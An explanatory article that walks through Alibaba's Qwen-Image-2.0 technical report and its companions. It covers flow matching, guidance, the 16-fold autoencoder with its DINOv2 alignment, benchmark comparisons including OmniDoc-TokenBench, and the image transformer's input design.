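# Alibaba's technical report on the Qwen-Image-2.0 image model

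## What Qwen-Image-2.0 is and how image models of its kind work

Qwen-Image-2.0 is an AI model that generates pictures from written descriptions and edits existing pictures on instruction. The Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba launched it in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy...*, it has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), down from 20 billion in its predecessor, and works natively at 2048 by 2048 pixels.

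*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published three months later on 11 May 2026, explains how the team built and trained the model. The Decoder's article *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression...* lists four changes: a network that compresses images more heavily than before, a reworked image transformer (the network that generates the picture), a module that expands short prompts into detailed descriptions, and a drop in the number of generation steps from 40 to 4. The ordinary model still takes 40 steps, and the four-step model is a separate, "distilled" version that the team trained to reproduce the ordinary model's results in less time.

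The companion *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the compression network, though its footnote says that Qwen-Image-2.0 uses an intermediate variant. Another companion, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), covers the later tuning to human preferences. Alibaba has since released Qwen-Image-3.0, on 21 July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Qwen-Image 3.0成全能打工仔！一键搞定专业图文物料，还能直出神图* (2026). Qwen-Image-2.1 followed in September, despite its lower number, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026).

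### The first Qwen-Image

Alibaba released the first Qwen-Image on 4 August 2025 and promoted it mainly for its ability to render text. Earlier image models were known for garbling signs and captions. Qwen's launch post showed a bookshop window with four legible book titles, a slide with six captioned icons, and a four-line poem on a sheet of paper that took up less than a tenth of the picture. One book title was misspelled in the prompt as "The slient patient", and the model reproduced the error. The model could also write Chinese, which is harder for image models because the script has thousands of characters, many of them rare in training images.

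*Qwen-Image Technical Report* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an image transformer of 20 billion parameters, guided by a 7-billion-parameter language model called Qwen2.5-VL. It was trained on images of up to 1328 by 1328 pixels. The software developer Simon Willison (2025, *Qwen-Image*) gave the download size as 53.97 gigabytes, which is about what the combined 27 billion parameters take up at two bytes each. Wu and colleagues also trained for changes of style, objects, wording and pose, and treated depth estimation (working out how far away each part of a scene is) as a kind of edit. In practice, though, users needed separate models for generating and editing images, while Qwen-Image-2.0 does both.

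Zhao and colleagues name five things that image models, their own earlier ones included, still did badly:

- rendering very long passages of text;
- lettering in many languages;
- photographic realism at high resolution;
- following complex instructions reliably;
- running cheaply enough for everyday use.

Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one launch demonstration, it wrote out nearly all of the "Preface to the Poems Composed at the Orchid Pavilion", a fourth-century Chinese essay of a little over 300 characters. The Qwen team said that a handful of the characters were wrong.

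### From prompt to picture

One prompt in Zhao and colleagues' report is for a Chinese ink wash painting with the complete text of *Yellow Crane Tower*, a Tang-dynasty poem, at the top left. The prompt includes the poem's name but none of its lines, and no details about the scenery, the brushwork or the size of the characters.

The request first goes to a language model called the Prompt Enhancer, which rewrites it as a long, structured description. For this request, the description can include the poem, line by line, along with a layout and a scene. The image network then has to draw characters given in the prompt, instead of producing the poem from its title alone.

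The rewritten prompt then goes to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input. Qwen3-VL splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, so "crane" in this prompt is represented as a bird rather than a construction machine. The image network works only from these lists, and Qwen3-VL writes no answer at this stage. In the first Qwen-Image, the team took the lists from the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL. They put the same instruction before every prompt, telling the model to describe the image's colours, quantities, text, shapes and spatial relationships, so that the lists would carry visual detail.

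The image starts as noise, a grid of random numbers with the same shape as a compressed image. This compressed form is called a latent. The image transformer takes the noisy latent and the encoded prompt and computes how each number in the latent should change to remove some of the noise. The system applies a small part of that change, which is one denoising step, and runs the transformer again on the result. After 40 steps, the latent is clean. Different starting noise produces a different image from the same prompt, so image software usually lets the user set a "seed", the number that determines the starting noise.

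A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a latent and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. Generation needs only the decoder, which turns the finished latent into pixels in one pass at the very end. Editing works the same way, except that the encoder also compresses the user's own picture, and the transformer receives that latent along with the text.

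### Latents and tokens

Most large image models run diffusion on latents instead of pixels because it takes less computation. This approach is called latent diffusion. The first Qwen-Image is a convenient worked example because Wu and colleagues published its full configuration.

A picture of 1328 by 1328 pixels consists of about 5.3 million numbers, since each pixel has three colour values. The first model's VAE shrinks each side eightfold, to a grid of 166 by 166 positions, and stores 16 numbers at each position, for a total of about 441,000, a twelfth of the original. The transformer then groups the grid into patches of two by two positions and treats each patch as one image token, so the whole picture becomes 83 by 83 tokens, or 6,889.

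The number of tokens matters so much because a transformer compares every token with every other one. With 6,889 image tokens, that makes about 47 million pairs in each layer at each denoising step. At 2048 by 2048 pixels and otherwise the same settings, the picture would have 16,384 tokens and 268 million pairs, nearly six times as many. Two of the five goals, realism at 2K and low compute use, therefore conflict strongly, and the team addresses this partly through the new model's stronger compression (16-fold per side).

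Compression can lose detail, and small lettering degrades first. Wu and colleagues treat the VAE's reconstruction quality as an upper bound on the quality of anything the model can generate. If the latent cannot represent a thin pen stroke, the decoder cannot draw it, however good the transformer is.

### Flow matching

A diffusion model learns from spoiled images. Training mixes noise into real pictures in varying amounts, and the network learns to undo the damage. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a form of this called flow matching, for which Xu and colleagues give the equations. Let x_0 be the latent of a training image, and let "noise" be a grid of the same shape whose numbers come at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A variable t between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

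x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · noise

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between, the latent moves along a straight line from one to the other, and its velocity along that line is constant:

v = noise − x_0

For each training example, the software picks an image and its caption, draws some noise and a value of t, and computes the mixture. The network receives x_t, t and the encoded caption, and outputs an estimate of v. Training then adjusts the parameters to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the true v. Nothing in this objective measures whether a picture looks good, and Xu and colleagues give that gap as their reason for adding reinforcement learning afterwards. (Anyone who compares the two generations of reports should know that Wu and colleagues run t the other way, from noise at 0 to the image at 1, which flips the sign of the velocity.)

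Generation follows the line backwards. The system starts from noise at t = 1, asks the network for the velocity, and moves a short distance Δ against it:

new x = x_t − Δ · v

For example, suppose a latent is a single number, with a value of 1 for the image and 0.6 for the noise. At t = 0.75 the mixture is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the velocity is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. One denoising step with Δ = 0.25 gives 0.7 − 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.8, which is the mixture that the first formula gives for t = 0.5. Two more steps of the same size give 1, the clean image.

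### Why one step is not enough

A single large step would have worked just as well in that example, because the line is straight and the example used the true velocity. The true velocity depends on x_0, the image, which does not exist yet when a user asks for a picture. The network has only the noisy latent and the prompt, which fit many images, and training on squared error pushes its output towards the average velocity over them. At t = 1 the latent holds no information about any image, so the average covers every picture that suits the prompt. One step of length 1 would land on the mean of those pictures, which is a blur.

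A slightly larger toy case shows how small steps get around this. Suppose the prompt allows just two pictures, equally common, with one-number latents of +1 and −1. The best possible estimate then has an exact formula. Given x_t, the average of the two pictures, weighted by how well each fits, is tanh((1 − t) · x_t / t²), where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1. The velocity is the difference between x_t and that average, divided by t. From a starting noise of 0.6, one step of length 1 ends at 0, halfway between the pictures and equal to neither. Four steps of length 0.25 go like this:

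| t | Latent before the step | Average picture | Velocity | Latent after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.62 | −0.52 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.00 | −2.02 | 1.00 |

The run ends on +1, a real picture. At first, the average is 0 and the step only shrinks the noise. By the halfway point, the latent fits one picture clearly better than the other, the average has shifted toward that picture, and the velocity has changed sign. The remaining steps move the latent the rest of the way there. Similarly, at full scale, Xu and colleagues observe that the steps nearest to pure noise determine the image's overall structure and layout.

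Four steps are enough here only because the toy example is so small. A real latent has hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, and a real prompt fits an enormous range of pictures. The Qwen team uses 40 steps for the ordinary Qwen-Image-2.0, and the example code that Qwen (2025) published with the first model uses 50. To generate images in four steps, a real model has to learn something other than the average velocity, which requires a separate round of training.

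### Guidance and the count of network passes

Left to itself, a network with this training tends to follow the prompt too loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, or CFG. At each step the system runs the image network twice on the same latent, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

v = v_without + w · (v_with − v_without)

If the network outputs 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the prompt adds 0.3. The guidance strength w multiplies that difference. At w = 1 the result is 0.5, and at w = 4, the setting in Qwen's example code for the first model, it is 0.2 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.4. Raising w makes images match their prompts better, though too high a setting tends to produce garish colours and less variety. The same code also accepts a "negative prompt", a description of what the picture should avoid. The network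 uses it in the second pass, which would otherwise have no prompt.

The network can make sensible predictions without a prompt only if it has been trained on examples that lack one. Zhao and colleagues therefore dropped the prompt from about one in ten training examples (a dropout rate of 0.1) in all three main training stages.

Guidance also increases the computing needed to make a picture. The standard measure of that computing is the number of function evaluations, or NFE, which counts complete passes through the image network. Prompt rewriting, encoding and decoding each happen once per picture, but the image network runs at every step, and in a model with many steps it usually accounts for most of the computing. Guidance doubles the number of passes, so 40 steps take 80 passes instead of 40, and the first model's 50 steps take 100.

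Guidance usually doubles the number of network passes per step, but a network can learn to output the guided velocity directly. In the last stage of their reinforcement learning work, Xu and colleagues trained a "student" network, running without guidance, to match the velocities of "teacher" networks running with it, so the student needs only one pass per step. A step count alone therefore leaves the number of network passes uncertain by a factor of two. Zhao and colleagues compare pictures from "40 sampling steps" with pictures from "4 NFEs". The saving in network passes is tenfold if the 40-step model outputs the guided velocity directly, and twentyfold if it still runs the second pass.

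## The autoencoder that compresses images 16-fold per side

Generating an image takes a number of network passes, and the autoencoder can reduce the computation in each one. Shrinking images 16-fold per side instead of eightfold leaves exactly as many numbers in the latent as before. A headline in The Decoder described the change as double the compression, which is true only of the sides of the grid.

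### What "double the compression" means

Researchers describe an autoencoder's output with a shorthand in which f is the reduction per side and c, for "channels", is the count of numbers at each grid position. The first Qwen-Image has an f8c16 autoencoder and Qwen-Image-2.0 has an f16c64 one. A picture of 2048 by 2048 pixels consists of 12,582,912 colour values, and the two autoencoders store it like this:

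| | f8c16 | f16c64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 256 × 256 | 128 × 128 |
| Positions | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Numbers per position | 16 | 64 |
| Numbers in total | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Share of the original colour values | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The new grid has a quarter of the positions and four times as many numbers at each. For an image of height H and width W, Zhang and colleagues write the total as

N = C · H · W / f²

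and treat it as the main limit on how faithfully a decoder can rebuild the image. Doubling f cuts N to a quarter unless C rises fourfold to make up for it. Zhao and colleagues chose 64 channels for this reason, to keep the same total as the usual f8c16 design.

Extra channels add very little computation to the transformer. Its first layer multiplies each token by a matrix to produce a vector of fixed length, and the later layers work on vectors of that length. In the first Qwen-Image, the length is 3,072 (24 attention heads with 128 numbers each). Using 256 numbers per token instead of 64 makes the first and last layers slightly larger and doesn't change the others.

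### How many tokens reach the transformer

Zhang and colleagues argue for stronger compression because it reduces the number of tokens. In their formula the transformer receives H · W / f² tokens, so going from f8 to f16 would leave a quarter of the tokens and a sixteenth of the token pairs. But the formula assumes that every grid position becomes a separate token, whereas the first Qwen-Image combined each two-by-two patch of positions into one token.

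Hugging Face's *QwenImageTransformer2DModel*, the documentation for a common software version of that transformer, lists a patch size of 2 and 64 input channels. An old token thus carried 4 × 16 = 64 numbers and covered 16 by 16 pixels. One position of the new f16c64 grid also carries 64 numbers and covers 16 by 16 pixels. Whether the token count falls depends on the patch size of the new transformer. For a 2048 by 2048 picture, the possibilities are:

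| Autoencoder | Patch size | Pixels per token | Numbers per token | Tokens | Pairs per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f8c16 (first Qwen-Image) | 2 | 16 × 16 | 64 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| f16c64 | 1 | 16 × 16 | 64 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| f16c64 | 2 | 32 × 32 | 256 | 4,096 | 17 million |

The new compression would save the transformer as much as the formula implies if the patch size is 2, but nothing if it is 1. Zhao and colleagues do not give the patch size in describing the architecture and training, so outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence.

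Some evidence favours patch size 1. When Zhang and colleagues tested how well a small diffusion model learns from different latents, they used patch size 2 with f8 autoencoders and patch size 1 with f16 ones. At the test's resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, both combinations produce 256 tokens. This makes the comparison fair, because every model gets the same amount of computing, but it also means the f16 models had no advantage in token count.

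Image sizes for the open successor, Qwen-Image-2.1, suggest patch size 2. In *Qwen-Image-2.1*, a third-party guide to running the model, Unsloth tells users to choose image sides divisible by 32. The model's native sizes follow this rule. For example, 2528 by 1696 pixels is 79 by 53 blocks of 32. Tokens of 16 by 16 pixels would require only multiples of 16, such as the first Qwen-Image's training size of 1328 pixels, which is not divisible by 32. An f16 autoencoder with patch size 2 would explain the new rule, but so would an f32 autoencoder with patch size 1 or an unrelated software constraint. Version 2.1 may also differ from 2.0.

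Tokens of 32 by 32 pixels therefore seem more likely than not in version 2.1 and plausible in 2.0. The Decoder wrote that harder compression makes the image model faster and cheaper to train, which is correct if the patch size stayed at 2 and mostly wrong if it went down to 1. Even with a patch size of 1, the new autoencoder could help. Merging four neighbouring positions just places their numbers side by side, whereas an f16 encoder learns to produce all 64 numbers for the block together, and its training can make them easier for a diffusion model to learn.

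### Compression, reconstruction and diffusability

Zhao and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between compression, reconstruction and diffusability, which is how easily a diffusion model learns to generate the latents. If the autoencoder compresses harder with the same number of channels, the decoder lacks the information to restore fine detail. Adding channels brings the detail back, but the diffusion model then has to learn more numbers at every position and how they depend on one another, so it learns more slowly and produces worse pictures.

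Two measures make the trade-off visible. The usual one for reconstruction is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

Here 255 is the largest value a colour can take. The score is in decibels (dB), and higher is better, with each extra 3 dB meaning about half the squared error. To measure diffusability, researchers train a diffusion model on the latents and score the pictures it makes, commonly with the generative Fréchet inception distance (gFID). This metric runs a large set of generated pictures and a large set of real ones through an image classifier, then measures how far apart the statistics of the classifier's internal features are. A lower gFID is better.

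Zhang and colleagues compared many existing autoencoders on both measures. Three with 16-fold compression per side went wrong in different ways:

| Autoencoder | Setting | PSNR on ImageNet photographs | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-0.1-CI16x16 | f16c16 | 25.13 | 15.21 |
| Step-Video-T2V | f16c64 | 31.54 | 33.53 |
| RAE-DINOv2-B | f16c768 | 19.24 | 6.64 |

Cosmos, with only 16 numbers per position, rebuilds images poorly. Step-Video has the same f16c64 format as Qwen-Image-2.0 and rebuilds them far better, but the diffusion model trained on its latents did much worse. Surprisingly, RAE has an excellent gFID, even though its 768 numbers per position should make its latents the hardest to learn. These latents are the features of DINOv2, an image-analysis network trained on unlabelled pictures. The features place similar things close together, which seems to matter more for training a diffusion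 model than the number of channels. However, they keep too little fine detail to rebuild the picture accurately, and RAE's PSNR is only 19.24.

Based on cases like these, the Qwen team uses enough channels for good reconstruction, then trains the autoencoder so that its latents resemble DINOv2's features in structure while keeping the detail.

### Shortcuts from pixels to latents

An encoder shrinks its input in several stages and loses some sharp detail, such as the edges of letters, at each one. A deep encoder has trouble learning to keep that detail through every stage. To address this, Zhao and colleagues used residual autoencoding, a method from the DC-AE autoencoders of Junyu Chen and colleagues. It adds shortcuts that carry information past the learned layers, so those layers only have to compute a correction to what the shortcuts deliver.

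The shortcut has no learned parameters. It uses an operation called space-to-channel, which shrinks the grid by rearranging its values without discarding any. For example, four neighbouring pixels with three colour values each become one grid position with 12 values. The same operation turns a block of 16 by 16 pixels into one position with 768 values. Each position in the f16c64 latent holds only 64, so the learned layers still have to do a lot of compression, but they start with direct access to the pixels.

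Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of an f16c64 autoencoder from scratch: one without shortcuts, one with local shortcuts around individual stages, and one with a global shortcut from the input image past the early shrinking stages to the deeper layers. The global version learned markedly faster, and the team used it in all four autoencoders of the Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 series (f16c64, f16c128, f32c128 and f32c192).

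### A light encoder and a heavy decoder

In the published f16c64 autoencoder, the encoder has 76 million parameters and the decoder 248 million. The first Qwen-Image had a more even split of 54 and 73 million. Making the decoder larger makes sense because it isn't used while the image transformer is being trained, whereas the encoder has to turn every training picture into a latent. The decoder runs once at the end when a user generates a picture, so a large one slows each picture a little but doesn't slow training as a large encoder would.

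The encoder and decoder both use convolutions, which compute each position's new values from a small neighbourhood, instead of attention, which compares every position with every other. On a grid of 128 by 128 positions, attention involves 268 million pairs, while a convolution over three-by-three neighbourhoods involves about 147,000. Memory use grows in the same way, and an encoder's early layers work on far larger grids. Zhang and colleagues found no significant loss of quality when they removed attention. This is plausible because the network's main job is to preserve local detail, such as a pen stroke, which depends mostly on neighbouring pixels.

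### Training on small text

Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on billions of images. They filtered out blurry ones, because a network cannot learn sharp detail from them. They paid special attention to text, using optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images, to find pictures with many characters. They also collected screenshots of academic papers, slides, posters and web pages.

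The team also added synthetic pictures of English and Chinese text, with characters between 5 and 20 pixels in size. At 5 pixels, about ten characters fit into one block of 16 by 16 pixels, which the latent represents with 64 numbers. The team first rendered black text on white backgrounds, but autoencoders trained on these pictures did poorly on real images, where text often lies over photographs or patterns. So the team then placed the text on backgrounds taken at random from ordinary pictures.

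The team began training on general pictures at low resolution and raised the resolution to 2K. They gradually added real documents, and added synthetic text last. Throughout the text phases, they balanced documents with general pictures because textures and characters require different things from the network.

### Aligning the latents with DINOv2

The training objective has three parts:

total loss = L_recon + λ_lpips · L_lpips + λ_align · L_align

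L_recon is the average absolute difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. L_lpips is a perceptual loss that compares the two images through the features of a trained vision network, which penalises visible differences in texture and structure more than a pixel comparison does. The two λ factors set the weights. Only L_align concerns diffusability. It builds on VA-VAE, an f16c32 autoencoder by Yao and colleagues that introduced this kind of alignment.

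To compute it, the training software also feeds each picture to DINOv2, which produces a list of numbers s_p, called features, for each position p in a grid. A matrix W, trained along with the autoencoder, converts the latent z_p at the same position to a list of the same length, z′_p = W · z_p. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

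The first of the two alignment losses pulls each converted latent towards the DINOv2 feature at its own position. With N positions in total, it is

L_mcos = (1/N) · Σ_p max(0, 1 − cos(z′_p, s_p) − m_cos)

The margin m_cos sets how far the cosine can fall below 1 without penalty. If the cosine at some position is 0.7, it falls short by 0.3, so a margin of 0.1 means that position adds 0.2 to the sum. With a margin of 0.4, the position adds nothing, and the encoder can let the cosine drop as low as 0.6 to preserve more detail.

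The other loss compares pairs of positions:

L_mdms = (1/N²) · Σ_p Σ_q max(0, |cos(z′_p, z′_q) − cos(s_p, s_q)| − m_dist)

Suppose p is on a dog's ear and q is in the grass around it. If the cosine similarity between the two positions is 0.2 for DINOv2's features and 0.6 for the converted latents, the difference is 0.4, and with a margin of 0.1 the pair adds 0.3 to the sum. This loss preserves the pattern of similarities across the picture, including which regions belong together. The first loss alone can't guarantee this, because its tolerance allows two latents to be close enough to their targets but still have the wrong similarity to each other. L_align is the sum of the two losses.

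Zhang and colleagues also tried other vision networks as the model to imitate, including DINOv2's successor DINOv3, but DINOv2 gave the best results. A middle layer worked better than the final one because its features vary more smoothly across the picture and are easier for a latent to match. Blending several layers only added noise.

The team starts training with tight margins so that the latent space takes on DINOv2's structure early, then loosens them step by step so that the autoencoder can recover fine detail. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that the autoencoder inside Qwen-Image-2.0 needed strong early alignment for diffusability, and that relaxing the alignment later gave a better balance between diffusability and reconstruction.

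### Two losses the team dropped

Most autoencoders for image generation are trained with two further losses, and the Qwen team removed both.

Zhang and colleagues leave out the KL loss (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), which pushes the latents towards a standard bell curve. This loss is what makes an autoencoder variational, so the name VAE no longer quite fits. They give two reasons for omitting it. It limits how much information the latent can carry, which hurts reconstruction. It also conflicts with the alignment loss, because DINOv2's features need not follow a bell curve, and latents trained to match both match the features less well. In the team's experience, this slowed the later training of the diffusion model.

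The adversarial loss involves a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell rebuilt images from originals while the autoencoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Researchers usually add this loss to sharpen images that would otherwise look soft. Zhang and colleagues found that, with enough data and training time, the pixel and perceptual losses produce sharp images without it, and that dropping it makes training faster and more stable. The team had already reached this view with its first model. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the rebuilt images became so good that the discriminator could no longer provide a useful training signal.

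### How faithfully the autoencoder rebuilds images

Zhao and colleagues tested the new autoencoder on photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and on their own set of text-rich images. They report PSNR and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images.

| Autoencoder | ImageNet PSNR | ImageNet SSIM | Text PSNR | Text SSIM |
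|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen-Image, f8c16 | 33.42 | 0.9159 | 36.63 | 0.9839 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, f16c64 | 33.42 | 0.9225 | 32.81 | 0.9795 |
| FLUX.1-dev, f8c16 | 32.84 | 0.9155 | 32.65 | 0.9792 |
| Best other f16 autoencoder in the test | 31.54 | 0.8973 | 29.62 | 0.9641 |

On photographs, the old and new autoencoders have about the same PSNR, and the new one has a slightly higher SSIM. The new one does clearly worse on text, where its PSNR is 3.82 dB lower. That corresponds to about 2.4 times the squared error, or a typical error of nearly 6 on the 0-to-255 colour scale instead of nearly 4. This is awkward for a model whose makers emphasize lettering so much, though the new autoencoder still does about as well on this test as the one in FLUX.1-dev, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs.

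The drop may be so large partly because the first model's decoder was unusually well suited to the images in the in-house text test. Alibaba took that model's autoencoder from Wan2.1, its video model, and retrained only the decoder, partly on in-house text-rich images. Retraining raised the PSNR on the in-house test from 26.77 to 36.63, far above every rival. But on a different set of documents, which Zhang and colleagues assembled later, FLUX.1-dev beats the first Qwen-Image.

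Zhao and colleagues call their result state of the art on all metrics at 16-fold compression. Their table supports this but omits the autoencoder of FLUX.2-dev, which Black Forest Labs released in 2025. In the companion report, that autoencoder scores 34.34 dB and an SSIM of 0.9358 on the same ImageNet test, both better than Qwen-Image-2.0. It stores 128 numbers per position, compared with 64 for Qwen-Image-2.0, which gives it twice the room for detail. The claim would be accurate if limited to autoencoders with 64 channels or fewer.

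The companion report's f16c64 autoencoder is also a different network from the intermediate variant inside Qwen-Image-2.0. The variant is slightly larger, with 79 million parameters in the encoder and 259 million in the decoder, and it scores 33.42 dB on ImageNet against 32.72 for the published f16c64. The two reports give identical ImageNet scores for seven of the eight other autoencoders they have in common, so the gap almost certainly comes from the networks and not from how the team tested them. The companion report's text and generation scores are therefore good evidence about the method but only rough evidence about the autoencoder Alibaba deployed.

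### OmniDoc-TokenBench

PSNR is a poor guide to whether text is readable. If the last letter of "orange" comes out as an "o", few pixels change, so PSNR barely drops, but the word is wrong. Zhang and colleagues built OmniDoc-TokenBench to measure readability directly. It has about 3,000 images in English and Chinese from nine kinds of document, including newspapers, exam papers, financial reports and slides.

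The team cropped the images from the top left of each block of text in an existing collection, OmniDocBench. They resized each crop to 256 by 256 pixels so that a Chinese character takes up about 16 by 16 pixels and an English letter about 10 by 10. At this size the strokes are hard for an autoencoder to preserve, but OCR software can still read the originals. The team kept only images with 200 to 600 Chinese characters or 300 to 600 English ones. They removed near-duplicates by checking for overlapping strings of text, and discarded blurred or mostly blank images by hand.

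For each image, the same OCR program reads the original and the rebuilt version. The edit distance between the two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The score is the average over all images of

1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

The report calls this normalised edit distance, or NED, though a higher value means better agreement. If "orange" is read as "orango", one letter in six is substituted and the score is 0.833. The reference is the OCR reading of the original instead of the true text, so the OCR program's consistent errors don't count against the autoencoder. For example, misreading "rn" as "m" in both versions doesn't change the score.

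The results below include a gFID column for the generation test:

| Autoencoder | Setting | ImageNet PSNR | OmniDoc PSNR | OmniDoc NED | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | f8c16 | 31.29 | 20.54 | 0.8021 | 16.25 |
| First Qwen-Image | f8c16 | 33.42 | 24.94 | 0.9073 | 17.68 |
| FLUX.1-dev | f8c16 | 32.84 | 26.24 | 0.9546 | 25.41 |
| VA-VAE | f16c32 | 27.75 | 17.50 | 0.3488 | 6.03 |
| Step-Video-T2V | f16c64 | 31.54 | 23.69 | 0.8838 | 33.53 |
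| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | f16c64 | 32.72 | 26.00 | 0.9244 | 9.52 |
| FLUX.2-dev | f16c128 | 34.34 | 27.72 | 0.9535 | 10.61 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | f16c128 | 35.90 | 30.45 | 0.9617 | 10.29 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | f32c128 | 29.69 | 22.13 | 0.7065 | 15.05 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | f32c192 | 31.13 | 23.84 | 0.8555 | 18.33 |

On these documents, the published f16c64 autoencoder preserves text a little better than the first Qwen-Image's, the opposite of the in-house result. The NED scores correspond to about 30 errors in a 400-character passage with the new autoencoder, 37 with the old one and 18 with FLUX.1-dev's. The characters here are deliberately tiny, and the f16c64 autoencoder and these f8 ones would all reproduce a poster headline without trouble.

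The f16c128 version performs best, and Zhang and colleagues believe it is the first f16 autoencoder to keep text more legible than the f8 ones. The comparison is less lopsided than the labels suggest, because f16c128 has a coarser grid but stores 128 numbers per position, which makes its latent twice the size of an f8c16 latent. The f32c192 result is more striking. Its latent holds a quarter fewer numbers than f8c16's, on a grid with one sixteenth of the positions, yet it scores 0.8555, while competing f32 autoencoders score between 0.07 and 0.57.

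### How easily a diffusion model learns the latents

To test generation, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of SiT-XL, a standard research model, for each autoencoder. Each copy made 80 passes through ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. They then generated pictures without classifier-free guidance because the best guidance strength depends on the number of channels, so any single setting would have favoured some autoencoders.

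The published f16c64 autoencoder reached a gFID of 9.52, far better than the first Qwen-Image's 17.68 with the same number of tokens. The comparison with Step-Video, which scored 33.53, is more informative because its latents have exactly the same format, so the difference must come from how the developers built and trained the two models. The alignment loss is the obvious candidate, and Zhang and colleagues credit it, but comparing finished models cannot rule out the other differences.

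The Qwen team also writes that its models consistently outperform existing high-compression autoencoders in this test, but its own table shows a better gFID, 6.03, for VA-VAE, whose alignment method the team adopted. VA-VAE is worse at reconstruction, with 27.75 dB on ImageNet and an NED of 0.3488, which means that about two thirds of small characters come out wrong. An image model built on it could hardly produce a legible slide, so the Qwen team had good reason to accept a worse gFID.

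Small gaps in gFID deserve little weight. The first Qwen-Image and Wan2.1 share the same frozen encoder, so their latents are identical, yet their scores differ by 1.43, and the one with the better decoder scored worse. A gap of that size can evidently come from the decoder or from chance in training. The f16c64 autoencoder leads FLUX.2-dev by less than that, 9.52 to 10.61, but trails VA-VAE by more than twice as much.

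Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method resolves the three-way trade-off, but their series still shows a trade-off, though a milder one than older designs. At f32, going from 128 to 192 channels improves reconstruction by 1.44 dB and worsens gFID from 15.05 to 18.33. At f16, going from 64 to 128 channels also improves reconstruction and worsens gFID, but the change in gFID is small enough to be noise.

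As further evidence, they cite Qwen-Image-2.0 itself, a large model that uses latents of this kind and renders long texts. The model shows that the approach works far beyond ImageNet, but measuring how much the autoencoder contributed would require training the same large transformer on f8c16 latents as well, and neither report describes such a run.

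## The transformer that turns noise into an image

The image transformer produces the latents that the autoencoder decodes. It is a multimodal diffusion transformer, or MMDiT, a design that Patrick Esser and colleagues introduced in 2024. "Multimodal" means that text tokens and image tokens pass through the network together and influence each other in every layer.

### What goes into the sequence

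Before the first denoising step, Qwen3-VL encodes the prompt along with any pictures the user has supplied. The Qwen team kept Qwen3-VL's parameters fixed while training the image transformer to use its output. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives three reasons for choosing a vision-language model, at that time Qwen2.5-VL, over a text-only one. Qwen2.5-VL's training had already aligned its representations of words and pictures, it was still good at language, and it accepted pictures as input, which is useful for editing.

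Let x stand for the pictures and y for the text. Qwen3-VL produces picture features h_x and text features h_y. Zhao and colleagues then discard h_x and use the autoencoder's latents of the same pictures, E_x, in its place:

h = Concat(E_x, h_y)

Concat joins the two lists of tokens end to end. The formula omits the noisy latent of the picture that the model is making, which the sequence also has to contain. Learned input layers convert each text token to the same length as an image token. In the first Qwen-Image, that means going from 3,584 numbers to 3,072, according to Hugging Face's documentation.

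One network can therefore handle several tasks, which differ only in the tokens it receives:

| Task | Image tokens | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generating from text | Noisy latent of the new picture | Prompt |
| Editing one picture | Noisy latent, plus the clean latent of the user's picture | Instruction |
| Combining several pictures | Noisy latent, plus the clean latent of each picture | Instruction that refers to them |

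At the end of the pass, the software keeps only the output for the noisy tokens, which is the predicted velocity. The clean latents don't change, so the network can copy detail from them at every step.

*Qwen-Image Technical Report* confirms that the first Qwen-Image gave its transformer both kinds of picture information. The features from Qwen2.5-VL conveyed what the scene contained, and the latents conveyed its exact appearance. The team argued that an editing model needs both kinds of information to change the right thing and leave everything else alone.

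Much of the information in h_x can still reach the transformer after h_x is dropped. In a language model of this kind, each token's features depend on everything before it. If the pictures come before the instruction, the features for "the hat from the second picture" reflect which hat that is, and the latents supply its shape and colour. The new design also shortens the sequence. Zhao and colleagues don't compare the two designs, so it is unclear whether the change helped or hurt editing.

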